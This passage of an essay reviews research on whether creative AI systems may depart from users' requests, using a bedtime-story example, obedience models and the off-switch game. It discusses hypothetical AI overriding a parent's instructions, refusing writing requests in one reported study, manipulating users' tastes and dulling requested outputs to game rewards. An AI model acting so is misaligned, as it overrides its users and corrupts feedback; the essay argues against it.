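| Adherence | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Adherence helped predict enjoyment, and novelty hardly did. But resonance was the best predictor of both enjoyment and creativity ratings, which contradicts the paper's claim that people judge creativity mainly by novelty. Novelty may still matter to readers despite its low weight, because if an unusual plot makes a story more moving, this kind of model counts that effect under resonance.

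The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In the main table, which treats the eleven questions separately, fresh vocabulary has a weight of 0.436 for creativity and 0.089 for enjoyment, but the appendix gives 0.18 and −0.11. Keeping to the topic is the best predictor of enjoyment in the main table, but empathy is the best in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), a companion paper with the same readers and stories. With only 115 readers and eleven overlapping questions, small changes in the analysis can easily alter such weights. In the companion paper, fresh vocabulary also matters little for enjoyment, but a fresh plot, another kind of novelty, has 13.9 per cent of the weight, compared with 20.8 per cent for empathy. Some kinds of novelty may therefore matter more to readers than the −0.03 in the table suggests.

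The results may also depend on how the researchers produced the stories. They told Gemini to maximise one quality in each tone and to "sacrifice whatever necessary" for it. The surreal stories were the most novel, averaging 5.29 against 4.59 for the melancholic ones, but they scored lower on value, at 4.34 against 5.15. A writer who wanted a story both strange and coherent would not have given that instruction. The researchers also state that a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, raised creativity and reduced enjoyment, but their methods section describes no such test, and the model wrote all 12 stories at the default temperature.

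Sathya and colleagues make a further argument from the 41 readers who raised their creativity rating after the detailed questions. These readers had enjoyed their stories less than those whose rating stayed the same (3.25 against 4.74). But readers who raised their rating must have started below the maximum of 7, and low creativity ratings tended to go with low enjoyment. We would therefore expect this difference even if reflection had nothing to do with enjoyment.

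For the parent, the main difficulty is that "adherence" here means how well a story matched the topic and tone printed above it. The Kyoto readers who judged this had not asked for anything, and neither had the 43 listeners who rated unfinished music. The melancholic stories scored 5.88 for adherence because they were labeled as melancholic. If the same readers saw output C under the label "happy ending", they would presumably score it much lower, but we don't know how much less they would enjoy it.

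### Surprises that people use

People who are making something can use a surprise as well as enjoy it. In *Playing Along*, Vidra, Kimron and colleagues (2025) had people improvise stories with a language model in a game called "Yes! and…", in which each player accepts what the other has said and adds to it. Evaluations found no difference in novelty, value or surprise between these stories and ones that two people had made together. The researchers argue that the model's "hallucinations", the invented statements that usually count as errors, were useful material for the story.

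The game suits a surprising partner unusually well. Its rules require invention, so a model that suddenly adds that the lighthouse can swim is following its instructions. The other player must also accept the idea, whereas the parent is free to reject it. The researchers compared AI partners with human ones, not predictable partners with unpredictable ones, so their result doesn't show how much the inventions improved the stories.

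Unexpected ideas seem to survive in less structured collaborations. *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) measured how much each turn in a jointly written story differed from what came before and from what came after. Turns that broke with the earlier story tended to shape the later one. The effect was strong whether the person or the AI introduced the new idea, but stronger when the person did. An idea can last without being good, particularly if neither partner knows how to remove it.

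People sometimes keep AI output they did not ask for. In *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025), two people designing together got a picture with a broken moon that their prompts had not mentioned and chose it for their final submission. Another pair were puzzled by an image until they noticed that it matched lines of the poem connected with their theme. A participant in *Reflecting on Creative-Boundaries with an AI Co-Doodler* (2026) abandoned a clear plan because of something the drawing program added, and called it "a happy accident". One novice artist in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) said that failed outputs could be more helpful than successful ones.

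These examples show that a departure can be welcome, but not how often. People remember the surprising picture they kept better than the many they deleted. Reactions to the same tool also differ. In *PlayWrite* (2026), a study of a system for acting out stories in virtual surroundings, some users treated the AI's unexpected moves as material, while others felt they were losing control. *Fabula* (2026) reports mixed opinions among experienced writers about whether a storytelling tool gave them surprise, ownership and pride. Novices and people from film rated the tool's support for creativity highest, and theatre makers rated it lowest, but the study had only 25 participants, so each of these groups must have been small.

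The stage of the work also matters. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 professional designers, video editors and other creatives for *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. The professionals compared four models' outputs for the same prompt at three stages: finding ideas, developing a mock-up and refining a nearly finished piece.

For product videos, Google's Veo 3.1 won 61.1 per cent of its comparisons at the ideas stage. At the refinement stage, where many prompts asked for a specific edit, its average score for following the prompt fell from 3.84 to 2.78 out of 5, and the professionals criticised it for adding new elements. The system in the spelling example likewise added a scene to the parent's story.

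This fits the idea that people want less surprise as a piece nears completion, but the evidence has weaknesses. The four video models' ratings did not differ significantly at the refinement stage. Veo may also have added things because it is bad at editing, in which case its additions would have been poor as well as unwanted. Hopkins and colleagues infer a loose order of priorities from the professionals' comments. An output must first be usable. Among usable outputs, the ranking depends mostly on how well they follow the prompt, and visual appeal decides between close ones. If parents judge stories the same way, output C would need to be much better than B for them to prefer it.

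A user may enjoy a surprise that doesn't improve the work. Rick, Heyman and colleagues (2025) found in *How far afield should you go when being creative?* that people who saw a more diverse set of ideas were more satisfied with their results, but independent evaluators judged the ideas they selected to be less innovative, less inspiring and less enjoyable. Satisfaction may be enough for the parent, but a publisher would want to know what other readers thought.

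### When the AI disagrees

An AI can also surprise people by telling them their ideas are weak. Chatbots tend to be agreeable, but psychologists have found that a dissenting member can stop a group from settling on the obvious answer. *When AI Says No* (Bouter and Saunders, 2025) tested whether a dissenting AI would have the same effect on writers.

In one study, 22 people were given a short story with its ending removed, and each wrote three endings. The language model Llama 3.1, instructed either to dissent or to conform, then commented on the endings. Each person wrote three more, using the feedback however they liked, and three experts ranked the 66 new endings from most to least creative.

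On average, the experts ranked the dissent group's endings higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). It was significant for one expert (p = 0.041) but not for the other two (p = 0.254 and p = 0.404). These tests were one-sided, so they could detect only a difference in the direction the researchers predicted. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values, and the difference would then not be significant for any expert.

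The experiment compared 66 endings, but they came from only 22 writers, so one talented writer in the dissent group could have put three endings near the top of the list. Bouter and Saunders give the sample size as 22 but do not explain how they combined each writer's three endings. If the test treated all 66 as independent, the evidence is weaker than p = 0.111 suggests. The dissent group may also have had better writers from the start, because the experts didn't rank the endings written before the feedback. Ranking both sets would have shown how much each writer improved.

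Writers found the dissenting system harder to use, averaging 2.36 against 1.90 for the conforming one on a five-point scale where higher means more effort (p = 0.050). But the researchers tested eight attitudes, and if the two systems were equally good on all eight and the tests were independent, at least one difference this large would still appear about a third of the time. Bouter and Saunders also suggest that people would be as willing to adopt a dissenting system as a conforming one, but a study of 22 people is too small to establish either claim.

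A larger experiment gives a better idea of how people respond to objections. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After the students finished a first draft, one group reviewed their own work, another worked through written questions about conflicts between the people affected, and the third received objections from an AI that spoke for those people.

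| Group | Ideas edited | New ideas added |
|---|---|---|
| Own review | 0.53 | 2.13 |
| Written questions | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| AI objections | 1.93 | 1.27 |

The objections mostly led students to fix ideas they already had. When the AI objected that older people might not use computers, one student changed a chatbot that answered every question into one that referred people to the city's call centre. But students who only read the written questions edited almost as much, and the difference was not significant. Much of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about objections, whoever raises them. Nobody outside the experiment judged whether the designs improved, and the students' own ratings did not differ significantly between groups.

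Students labelled about half of the AI's objections "useful" and about a quarter "not useful". They could also mark parts of the design that they did not want the AI to challenge further, and 11 of the 15 did. A parent might similarly welcome criticism of a story's plot but insist on keeping the happy ending.

In both experiments the AI disagreed with people without disobeying them. A harsh comment on a draft still fulfils a request for comment. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in *Beyond Compliance*. Twenty-two creative writers brought requests from their own work, such as completing a story or turning notes into an outline. The system refused, explained why it was inappropriate to ask an AI for this, and suggested alternatives such as visiting a café to look for material.

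Some writers found the refusals useful. One had been ready to adapt whatever the AI produced, but decided after the refusal to look for more sources first. Another writer, however, said that a refusal at the beginning, when their thoughts were least clear, might make them "give up easier". Writers were generally more open to refusals of creative tasks than of technical ones, such as checking grammar. The study records what people thought of the refusals, but not whether they wrote better stories afterwards. It is also weak evidence about output C, because a parent who receives C at least has a story to read.

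### Whether the work still feels like theirs

Surprising help can leave people with better work that feels less like their own. Psychologists call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership, which can differ from legal ownership.

*Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024) reports an experiment in which 180 people devised plans for things like a community garden or a better supermarket. Everyone worked alone first and then with GPT-4, which had instructions to favour one side of an issue, such as automation or human labour, or to stay neutral. People's average sense of ownership was 3.87 out of 5 for the plans they made alone. With GPT-4, it was 2.59 when the AI shared their values, 2.68 when it was neutral and 2.98 when it opposed them.

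Ownership did not differ significantly between the three AI groups, so there was no sign that an opposing AI reduced people's sense of ownership more than an agreeable one. The opposing AI did make the task harder than a neutral AI did. The comparison with working alone is harder to interpret, because the order never varied and one of the five ownership questions asked about the AI's influence. But people were also less likely to say that the answer was "fully my idea" when they worked with an AI, and these problems explain that result less easily.

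People's plans moved towards the AI's values. On a scale from 0 to 10, plans made with an AI favouring the upper end averaged 7.49, those made with an AI favouring the lower end averaged 3.65, and those made alone averaged 5.91. How influenced people felt did not correlate with how far the values in their plans had shifted. The parent will notice a sad ending on first reading, but might read twenty happy stories without noticing that the keeper always succeeds by working alone.

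People still feel less ownership of text they write with newer models. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people write an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI coach called Emma. On a seven-point scale, people's sense of ownership was about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email and 0.85 lower for the cover letter, although both felt like less work. Each kind of help was paired with a different kind of text, so the kind of text may explain some of the drop.

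The same experiment contained a fairer comparison, in which half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. They felt about 0.43 points more ownership than the other participants, even though they used more of the AI's text, so the amount of AI text is not the only thing that affects ownership. Suggestions in a writer's own style are probably also worded less surprisingly, so surprising wording might reduce ownership, but the study did not measure surprise.

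Prompt length may create a similar conflict. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people can feel more ownership of AI-assisted writing when the system gets them to write longer prompts. Longer prompts also usually leave the system less freedom, so a parent may have to give up some surprise to feel that the story is partly theirs.

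Writers in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) said they kept their sense of ownership by treating the AI's text as optional and having the final say. The tool's layout can also help. Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) found in *Beyond chat* that people felt they had contributed more when they and the AI could both edit a shared document than when they only had a chat window.

### The comparison nobody has made

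The studies suggest that people can enjoy and use surprises from an AI, that readers can find a story creative without enjoying it, and that people usually feel less ownership of work an AI helped them with. They don't establish whether people dislike departures from a request more than other surprises. To find out, researchers would have to give people two surprising responses to the same request, one that follows it and one that departs from it.

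For the lighthouse request, such an experiment would need something like Output F, a new story in which the storm comes, the keeper lights the lamp and the boat sinks anyway.

| | Happy ending, as requested | Sad ending |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | A | F |
| Surprising | B | C |

Comparing A with B would show what surprise adds when the system follows the request. Comparing B with C would show how much is lost when the system departs from it, provided that other readers, who had not seen the request, found the two stories equally good and equally surprising. The researchers would need F to tell whether people forgive a broken instruction more easily when the result is original. The participants would also have to write their own requests and have some use for the stories, because a stranger paid to rate output C does not need a bedtime story for a child.

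Such an experiment would need more people than most of those above. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, researchers need about 140 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point. Four groups would require about 560 people, nearly five times as many as in the Kyoto study.

An easier first step would be to reanalyse the judgements that Hopkins and colleagues have published. Their professionals compared different outputs for the same prompt and rated each one for adherence and visual appeal, so researchers could estimate how much extra appeal makes up for a lost point of adherence. However, other people had written the prompts, and an appealing picture may not be surprising.

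## When a creative system may depart from its user's wishes

Suppose a large experiment found that most parents forgave the sad ending of output C but a few were furious. A system would still have to decide what to write for one parent it knows very little about. Whether it may ever choose C depends on how well it can judge what that parent wants, and on whether good judgement would entitle it to overrule them.

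### When disobeying an order helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a person who gives a series of orders to a robot, a term the paper uses for any autonomous system. The person knows their own preferences but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, whose preferences it has to infer from the orders. Each time, it either carries out the order or does something else.

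In the mathematical version, every action has features, the person's preferences are a set of weights on those features, and an action's value is the weighted sum. The probability that the person orders an action a is proportional to

exp(value of a / β).

The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to 0 and chooses orders at random when β is very large. Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage as how much more value it produces, on average, than it would by following every order.

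A robot that always obeys has no autonomy advantage, meaning it can't do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot can do at least as well as an obedient one, on average, if it uses Bayes' theorem to combine all the orders so far and then chooses the action with the highest expected value. This robot obeys every order only if the person never gives a bad one. People who make more mistakes eventually benefit more from such a robot, but they have to wait longer, because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want.

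Milli and colleagues did not discuss creative work, so applying their model to bedtime stories extends it. Suppose a system can write only B or C, and some parents want comfort while others want to be moved. Either kind of parent may ask for the wrong ending out of habit or haste. With β set to 2, the formula gives the chances in the last column.

| Parent | Value of B | Value of C | Chance of asking for a happy ending |
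|---|---|---|---|
| Wants comfort | 8 | 3 | 92% |
| Wants to be moved | 6 | 8 | 27% |

The system starts by treating both kinds of parent as equally likely. If a parent first asks for a happy ending, the chance that they want to be moved falls to 23 per cent. Output B is then worth 7.5 on average and C 4.1, so the system follows the request.

Now suppose the parent asked for sad endings on the two previous nights. Even after tonight's request for a happy ending, the chance that they want to be moved is 96 per cent. The system treats the request as a slip and writes C, for an expected gain of 1.75 points. If the parent does want to be moved, they get a story worth 8 points instead of 6.

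But perhaps the parent read the two sad stories alone, and tonight's is for the child. In that case, output B is worth 8 and C is worth 3. Although the system was 96 per cent sure, it left the parent 5 points worse off by disobeying. It inferred the wrong preferences because it had no way to represent who the story was for.

Milli and colleagues tested similar mistakes in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features. When the robot's model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. A story system should therefore treat the audience, the hour and the child's age as possibly relevant, even if most such details turn out not to matter.

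They also found a way to detect some missing features, using a robot that always assumes whichever preferences best explain the orders it has received. After a single order, these are normally preferences that make the order a good one, so the robot should nearly always follow it unless no preferences could explain it. Suppose a system describes stories only by novelty, with the earlier scores of 1 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. Someone who likes novelty should ask for C, and someone who dislikes it should ask for A, so the system can't explain a clear preference for B. If it often meets such orders, its description of stories is probably missing something.

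The robot therefore obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulation, and checks how many it can explain individually. If it can't explain enough of them, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

The check wouldn't have helped the parent, though, because a request for a sad story and a request for a happy one each make sense alone. The system went wrong only when it combined requests made for different readers.

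The model also leaves out two things that matter in creative work. People may dislike being overruled, even by a system that has correctly guessed which story they would prefer. If being overruled lowers the parent's score by 2 points, the entire benefit of getting C disappears. And the robot can obey or disobey but can't ask a question or offer a choice, so the model makes disobedience look more necessary than it is.

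Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The case for erring toward obedience is stronger for stories than for some physical tasks. A self-driving car may have to ignore a child who accidentally switches it to manual control, whereas a system that writes a happy story by mistake can easily write a sad one afterwards.

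### Whether AI should share our taste

Milli and colleagues measure success by people's existing preferences, but some of the best art has gone against such preferences. Helliwell (2024) argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* that we should not want AI to be fully aligned with human aesthetic values.

Alignment researchers usually discuss moral values, such as the value of human life. Helliwell points out that their proposed solutions aim at human values in general, which include aesthetic ones. An AI that shared all our values would therefore share our taste in paintings and stories. Helliwell thinks this would be a loss, and cites it in support of the philosopher Martin Peterson's moderate value alignment thesis, that AI should align with some human values but need not match all of them all the time.

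Peterson's reasons are broader. As Helliwell explains them in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#14 Alice Helliwell*, people can be poor judges of what is good for them, individually and as a species. She thinks the same is true of art. If an AI had given people exactly what they thought they wanted, they would have missed out on work like Van Gogh's, which became popular only later.

Helliwell also suggests how an AI's taste might come to differ from ours. Some image-recognition systems rely more on texture than on shape, while people do the opposite. A system that detected our fondness for landscapes with trees might infer that we like green and fill its pictures with it. It might also have a different threshold for boredom and treat a tiny change to a picture as a new idea.

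Those examples sound like faults, but Helliwell thinks AI could also contribute new aesthetic values. She can't say what most of them would be, since people don't yet recognise them. Her best candidate is the weirdness of AI images with extra fingers on a hand or facial features in the wrong places. Some artists explore these mistakes, which interest people partly because a human painter wouldn't make them.

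One of the podcast's hosts wondered whether innovative art really needs new values. Perhaps people always valued beauty, and Van Gogh only broadened their idea of what was beautiful. In that case, an AI fully aligned with our deepest values could have painted like him. Helliwell replied that a system would have no way to learn about values that people don't know they have, but that she would concede the point if someone solved that problem.

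Peterson doesn't think aesthetic value can excuse everything. In one of her thought experiments, an AI learns that some people enjoy eating in the dark because it makes them notice the food more, and it decides to enrich the experience by permanently damaging their sight. The idea is creative, and it might count as a success for a system designed only to maximize aesthetic experience. Moral values therefore have to limit artistic ones, which is why her thesis calls for partial alignment rather than none.

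Helliwell makes a good case against AI that can only cater to existing taste. The case for output C is much weaker, because taste and instructions are different things. Van Gogh's unpopular pictures didn't replace ones that customers had ordered, and people could ignore them, as most did. A system can likewise have peculiar taste and still follow requests, as it would if it wrote output B for a public that hated talking furniture. People can also ask for work that challenges them, as Diaghilev did when he asked Cocteau to astonish him.

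The Van Gogh example is also selective, because we remember the rejected artists whom later generations admired and forget the much larger number whose work nobody came to like. Helliwell's argument supports offering some systems with unusual taste to people who want them, but it gives a system no reason to think that a particular parent is wrong about a particular ending.

### Independent standards and final decisions

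Helliwell's hope for new values would require a system to develop its own standards. This is the idea behind creative autonomy, which has three conditions. The system must be able to evaluate a work without asking anyone else's opinion. It must be able to start and guide changes to its standards without being told when or how. Neither its judgements nor these changes may be purely random.

A system that has learned exactly what its programmer likes meets the first condition but not the second, like an apprentice who never questions the master's taste. Cutting the system off from other people wouldn't make it independent, because the programmer would still have limited how its standards could develop. It has a better chance of independence if it learns from many critics who disagree. A single critic could keep correcting it until its preferences matched their own, but this would be harder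 for a large group because each member's influence would mix with the others'.

None of the three conditions mentions disobedience. A composing program that developed its own taste in melodies would be just as impressive if it could not refuse a request for a cheerful tune. In the lighthouse case, a system with creative autonomy might come to prefer stories in which equipment has grievances. It could then choose the sulking lamp and still give the parent a happy ending. The system would be applying its own standards within limits set by the parent.

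Some philosophers think creativity requires more than independent standards. Stokes and Paul argue in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* that people hesitate to call a program creative, even when its pictures are beautiful, because real creativity expresses agency. If they are right, and today's systems aren't agents, then output C is just a story that doesn't match the request, and the parent's instructions would not stifle a creative act.

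Even if a system is an agent, it doesn't follow that it may replace the ending. A human illustrator is an agent, and her agency entitles her to turn down a commission for a cheerful picture, but not to accept it and deliver a picture of a shipwreck. Agency might give a system some claim to refuse work, or to make stories for itself in its own time, but neither is the same as changing somebody else's story. Whether creativity requires agency therefore matters more for deciding who deserves the credit than for deciding who chooses the ending.

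In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026) want people to make the final decisions. In their proposal, a language model generates alternatives according to the user's specifications, and the user selects from them and sends back comments for another round. The model may advise the user on the choice but should explain its recommendations. The system also records its outputs so that others can see how the user and the model shared the work.

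Gallotta and colleagues give several reasons. People who accept a model's ideas passively may become less original, even after they stop using it. When a designer changes a vague requirement halfway through a project, a model may proceed on assumptions that the designer notices only much later. They also cite research in which users strongly preferred tools that worked with them over tools that worked for them, especially on exploratory and creative tasks.

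They also argue, less convincingly, that the way language models are built imposes an "insurmountable novelty ceiling" and prevents them from judging creative work properly. The experiments with primers are evidence against such a ceiling, since short pieces of advice led an unchanged model to produce about ten times as many distinct ideas. If human authority rested on the model's poor judgement, it would also weaken as the model improved.

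A better reason is that the story is for the parent and child. An editor with better judgement than a novelist still should not publish a different ending under the novelist's name. Gallotta and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds even though their argument about the ceiling fails. It is also compatible with most of what Helliwell wants, because a system with strange taste can suggest strange alternatives. The two positions conflict only if the strange work has to reach people who have declined it.

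### When the user's taste changes

Suppose a system wrongly writes story C, and the parent is annoyed. A month later, the parent finds themselves thinking about the keeper who flashes goodnight to nobody, and C has become their favourite story. It is natural to say the system was right after all.

The parent's later opinion is good evidence of the story's quality but poor evidence that the system was right to override their wishes, just as winning a reckless bet doesn't show that it was wise to place it. If twenty parents received story C against their wishes and one came to love it, the other nineteen still had a bad bedtime. A system that can't tell in advance which parent it is dealing with can't justify its choice by pointing to the one who changed their mind.

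The problem is harder when a system can predict that a user's preferences will change. Suppose a parent asks for a happy ending but will be glad next month that they didn't get one. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that alignment research often overlooks how values evolve. According to IEAI (2026), most widely used systems are built on the assumption that AI which follows people's preferences will also follow their values, although some preferences reflect people's needs and desires better than others.

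A creative system can also change what its user expects. If it writes varied stories for a parent over a month, the parent might rate them about 7 out of 10 throughout. If it writes only stories about storms, the parent might gradually forget that stories can be otherwise and rate each one 8 by the end of the month. If developers reward the system for the final ratings, it will learn to write only storm stories, because they raise the score by lowering the parent's expectations.

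In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people in ways they wouldn't want. They then compared eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and found that every one either permitted undesirable influence or was too cautious.

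The lighthouse case shows why a simple rule is hard to find. If the system judges every story by the parent's original taste, no story can count as having improved that taste. If it judges by their final taste, the month of storms looks like a success. The system could act only when the parent would approve by both standards, but then it could rarely offer anything that took time to appreciate.

Zhi-Xuan, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, instead proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. Whether a system may depart from the parent's wishes would then depend on the role the parent signed up for. A literature tutor may assign a difficult story and ask the student to persevere, but a bedtime assistant may not, even if it could predict the parent's future taste equally well. Someone who wants both kinds of help can use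 the system in both roles, provided it is always clear which role it is playing.

Even if a system may teach its user, it can be unclear what counts as teaching. One possible test is whether the influence would still work if the user knew about it. A music teacher can tell a student that a piece may sound ugly until the fifth hearing, and the student can decide to listen five times. A system that gradually stopped suggesting cheerful stories to a parent would probably fail the test, because a parent who knew would ask for them back.

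Openness isn't enough, because people tend to like things more just because they have encountered them before. A teacher could openly use repetition to make students fond of a terrible song. We should also ask whether the person can now tell good examples from bad ones. If a parent who has read several sad stories can see why C, with its unanswered signal, is better than F, in which the boat just sinks, they have learned something about sad stories. If they now like C and F equally, they may only have become used to sadness.

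A third test is whether the person can easily go back. The parent who has learned to enjoy C should still be able to get a happy story by asking for one. None of these tests is decisive, since people can be manipulated into a narrower taste they don't want to leave. But together they would rule out the month of storms and allow a tutor who recommends C and explains why.

### Churchill's portrait and Packard's medal

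Human artists sometimes give people work they don't want. In 1954, members of both Houses of Parliament commissioned Graham Sutherland to paint Winston Churchill for his eightieth birthday. Churchill hated the portrait, which showed him as old and grim. At the public presentation, he called it "a remarkable example of modern art", and the audience laughed. Lady Churchill later had it destroyed. Many people now regard its loss as a tragedy and admire the surviving studies for it.

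Sutherland's portrait of Churchill resembles output C in that it was a fine work that ignored what the recipient wanted, but Churchill wasn't the customer. He had hoped to appear in his robes as a Knight of the Garter, while the people who commissioned the painting wanted him in his ordinary parliamentary clothes, and Sutherland painted him in those. The commission also left Sutherland free to give him a grim expression. Sutherland may have followed his instructions and still produced a portrait that Churchill couldn't bear to own.

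A bedtime story can raise the same difficulty, since the parent requests it and the child hears it. The child may not like a story that follows the request. But even if the system expects the child to dislike the story, that doesn't always justify ignoring the parent, who knows the child much better than the system does.

The portrait is also a weak example of changed taste. As far as anyone knows, Churchill never came to like it, and its later admirers were other people, who weren't its subject. Their admiration would matter a great deal if Parliament had wanted a record for the nation, but not if it had wanted to please Churchill on his birthday.

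Employees also sometimes keep working on a new idea after a manager has ordered them to stop, which Mainemelis (2010) calls "creative deviance" in *Stealing Fire*. Organisations make this more likely by encouraging employees to come up with more ideas than they have the resources to develop. Managers then have to reject some ideas early, with little evidence, and inevitably reject some good ones.

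Chuck House, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, was developing a display monitor in a laboratory that specialised in oscilloscopes when management advised him to abandon the project. He took a prototype on holiday to California, showed it to potential customers along the way, and persuaded his manager to put it into production. The company sold more than 17,000 of the monitors. David Packard, the company's co-founder, later gave House a medal for "extraordinary contempt and defiance".

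House's defiance fits the model of obedience quite well. He shared the company's goal, thought the order was a mistake, and collected evidence that the people who gave it didn't have. A language model that guesses a parent's taste from two earlier requests has done nothing comparable.

Companies don't give medals for defiant projects that fail. Suppose one defiant project in twenty succeeds and brings in 10 units, and each of the twenty costs 1 unit. The company loses 10 units overall, even though its only famous case of defiance succeeded. To judge whether defiance is profitable, the company would need a record of the failures as well.

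House's conduct also differs from output C because he kept developing his idea but didn't send a monitor to a customer who had ordered an oscilloscope. A story system would come closest to this if it kept working on C after the parent had said they didn't want sad stories, then presented it later as a separate proposal. That would waste some computing power, but the parent would still have the happy story.

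The number of people affected matters as well. House risked his own career on one project, but a developer who trains a model to depart from requests whenever it is 90 per cent sure of doing better is deciding for everyone who uses it, and the model has no career at risk. If ten million requests met that threshold and the model's confidence was accurate, about a million of them would produce something worse than the user had asked for.

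### Asking, pairing, labelling and undoing

Sutherland would have needed weeks or months to paint a second, kinder portrait for Churchill to choose instead. A story system can write a second story in seconds, so it rarely has to choose between obeying the parent and showing them something better. It can ask first, deliver both versions, label what it changed, or make the change easy to undo. The table compares how well these options meet four objections to unrequested departures.

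| Course | The system may misread the user | The user should decide | The user can't judge an idea unseen | The system may shape the user's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Helps, if it asks about the purpose | Meets it | Doesn't meet it | Helps, if it explains its aim |
| Deliver both | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |
| Label the change | Helps the user notice | Meets it only in part | Meets it | Helps if the label is honest |
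| Easy undo | Helps once the user notices | Meets it if nothing has spread | Meets it | Doesn't meet it |

Gallotta and colleagues recommend asking the user for clarification when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. The parent's request for a happy ending is neither, so "Are you sure you want it to be happy?" would only be irritating. The parent also hasn't read C, so they can't tell from this question whether they would prefer it. A more detailed question would give away the plot.

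A better question is "Is this for a child to hear tonight?" The answer would tell the system whether the parent is reading privately or to a child at bedtime, a distinction it had missed, and the question reveals nothing about either story. Asking about the reader and the occasion is more useful than asking permission for a surprise the system can't describe without spoiling. The parent would need to answer only once, because the answer would also apply to the rest of the evening's requests.

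Delivering both stories lets the parent judge C by reading it. The values from the earlier example show when this is worthwhile. The last column assumes the parent picks the story they prefer, and does not count the effort of reading a second one.

| Chance that the parent wants to be moved | Only B | Only C | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 7.5 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 50% | 7 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 96% | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8 |

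Offering both stories helps most when the system is unsure. At 50 per cent confidence, it adds a full point to the value of the better single story, but at 96 per cent it adds only about 0.2, which may not justify the effort of reading both. However, when the story was for the child, the system was wrong despite its 96 per cent confidence. In that case C alone was worth 3, while offering both would still have been worth 8, because the parent would have known to choose B even if the system never discovered its mistake.

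This resembles the reasoning in research on whether a machine should let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), as summarised by Milli and colleagues, found that a robot's obedience depends on how uncertain it is about the person's preferences and how rational the person is. An uncertain system has a reason to leave the decision to someone who knows more. That reason is weaker if the person often chooses badly, but a parent who has just read two short stories is usually well placed to choose between them.

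Delivering both the requested story and an unrequested one can still go wrong. If developers reward a system whenever users pick the unrequested version, it may learn to make the requested one dull so that the other looks better. Developers should therefore judge the requested story by itself. A parent who asked for a happy story should see it first, with the sad one clearly separate, so that they don't start reading the wrong one aloud in a hurry. Few people want a second version of everything, so for a novel, a one-line description of the other ending would be more considerate than a second full draft.

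If a system changes the ending, it should at least tell the parent with a label. "This version ends sadly" takes a second to read and would keep the parent from reading the wrong ending aloud. A label would also have helped with the unrequested scene in the spelling example. It can be vague enough to keep some of the surprise, since "ends sadly" doesn't reveal that no light will answer. But if the system provides only C, even an honest label leaves the parent without the story they asked for.

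The system also can't label a change it doesn't know it made. A model that has miscounted syllables, for example, may report that every line is correct. Checking the output against each part of the request would catch some of these mistakes, but a model that misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand the check too. A record of the original request and every version is therefore more reliable than the system's own description of its changes. The parent can compare them or have another program do it.

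Undoing works well for text on a screen. If the system adds the scene with the glass of water, the parent can remove it with one click and lose only a few seconds. Undoing works less well once the text has left the screen, because the parent can delete C but the child has already heard it. The right to make reversible changes should therefore stop where other people start to rely on them. Even on the screen, users can undo only the changes they notice, so the system should label its changes.

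Undoing a system's changes may not undo their effect on a user's taste. A parent can restore last month's stories but not the expectations they had before reading them. Offering both versions doesn't solve this problem, because a system could influence the parent through the alternatives it repeatedly chose to show. If every happy story were paired with a sad one, the parent might slowly come to prefer sad stories without deciding to. A setting that turns off the pairing, and an occasional month without it, would give the parent some way to find out whether they had learned to like sad stories or had only grown used to them.
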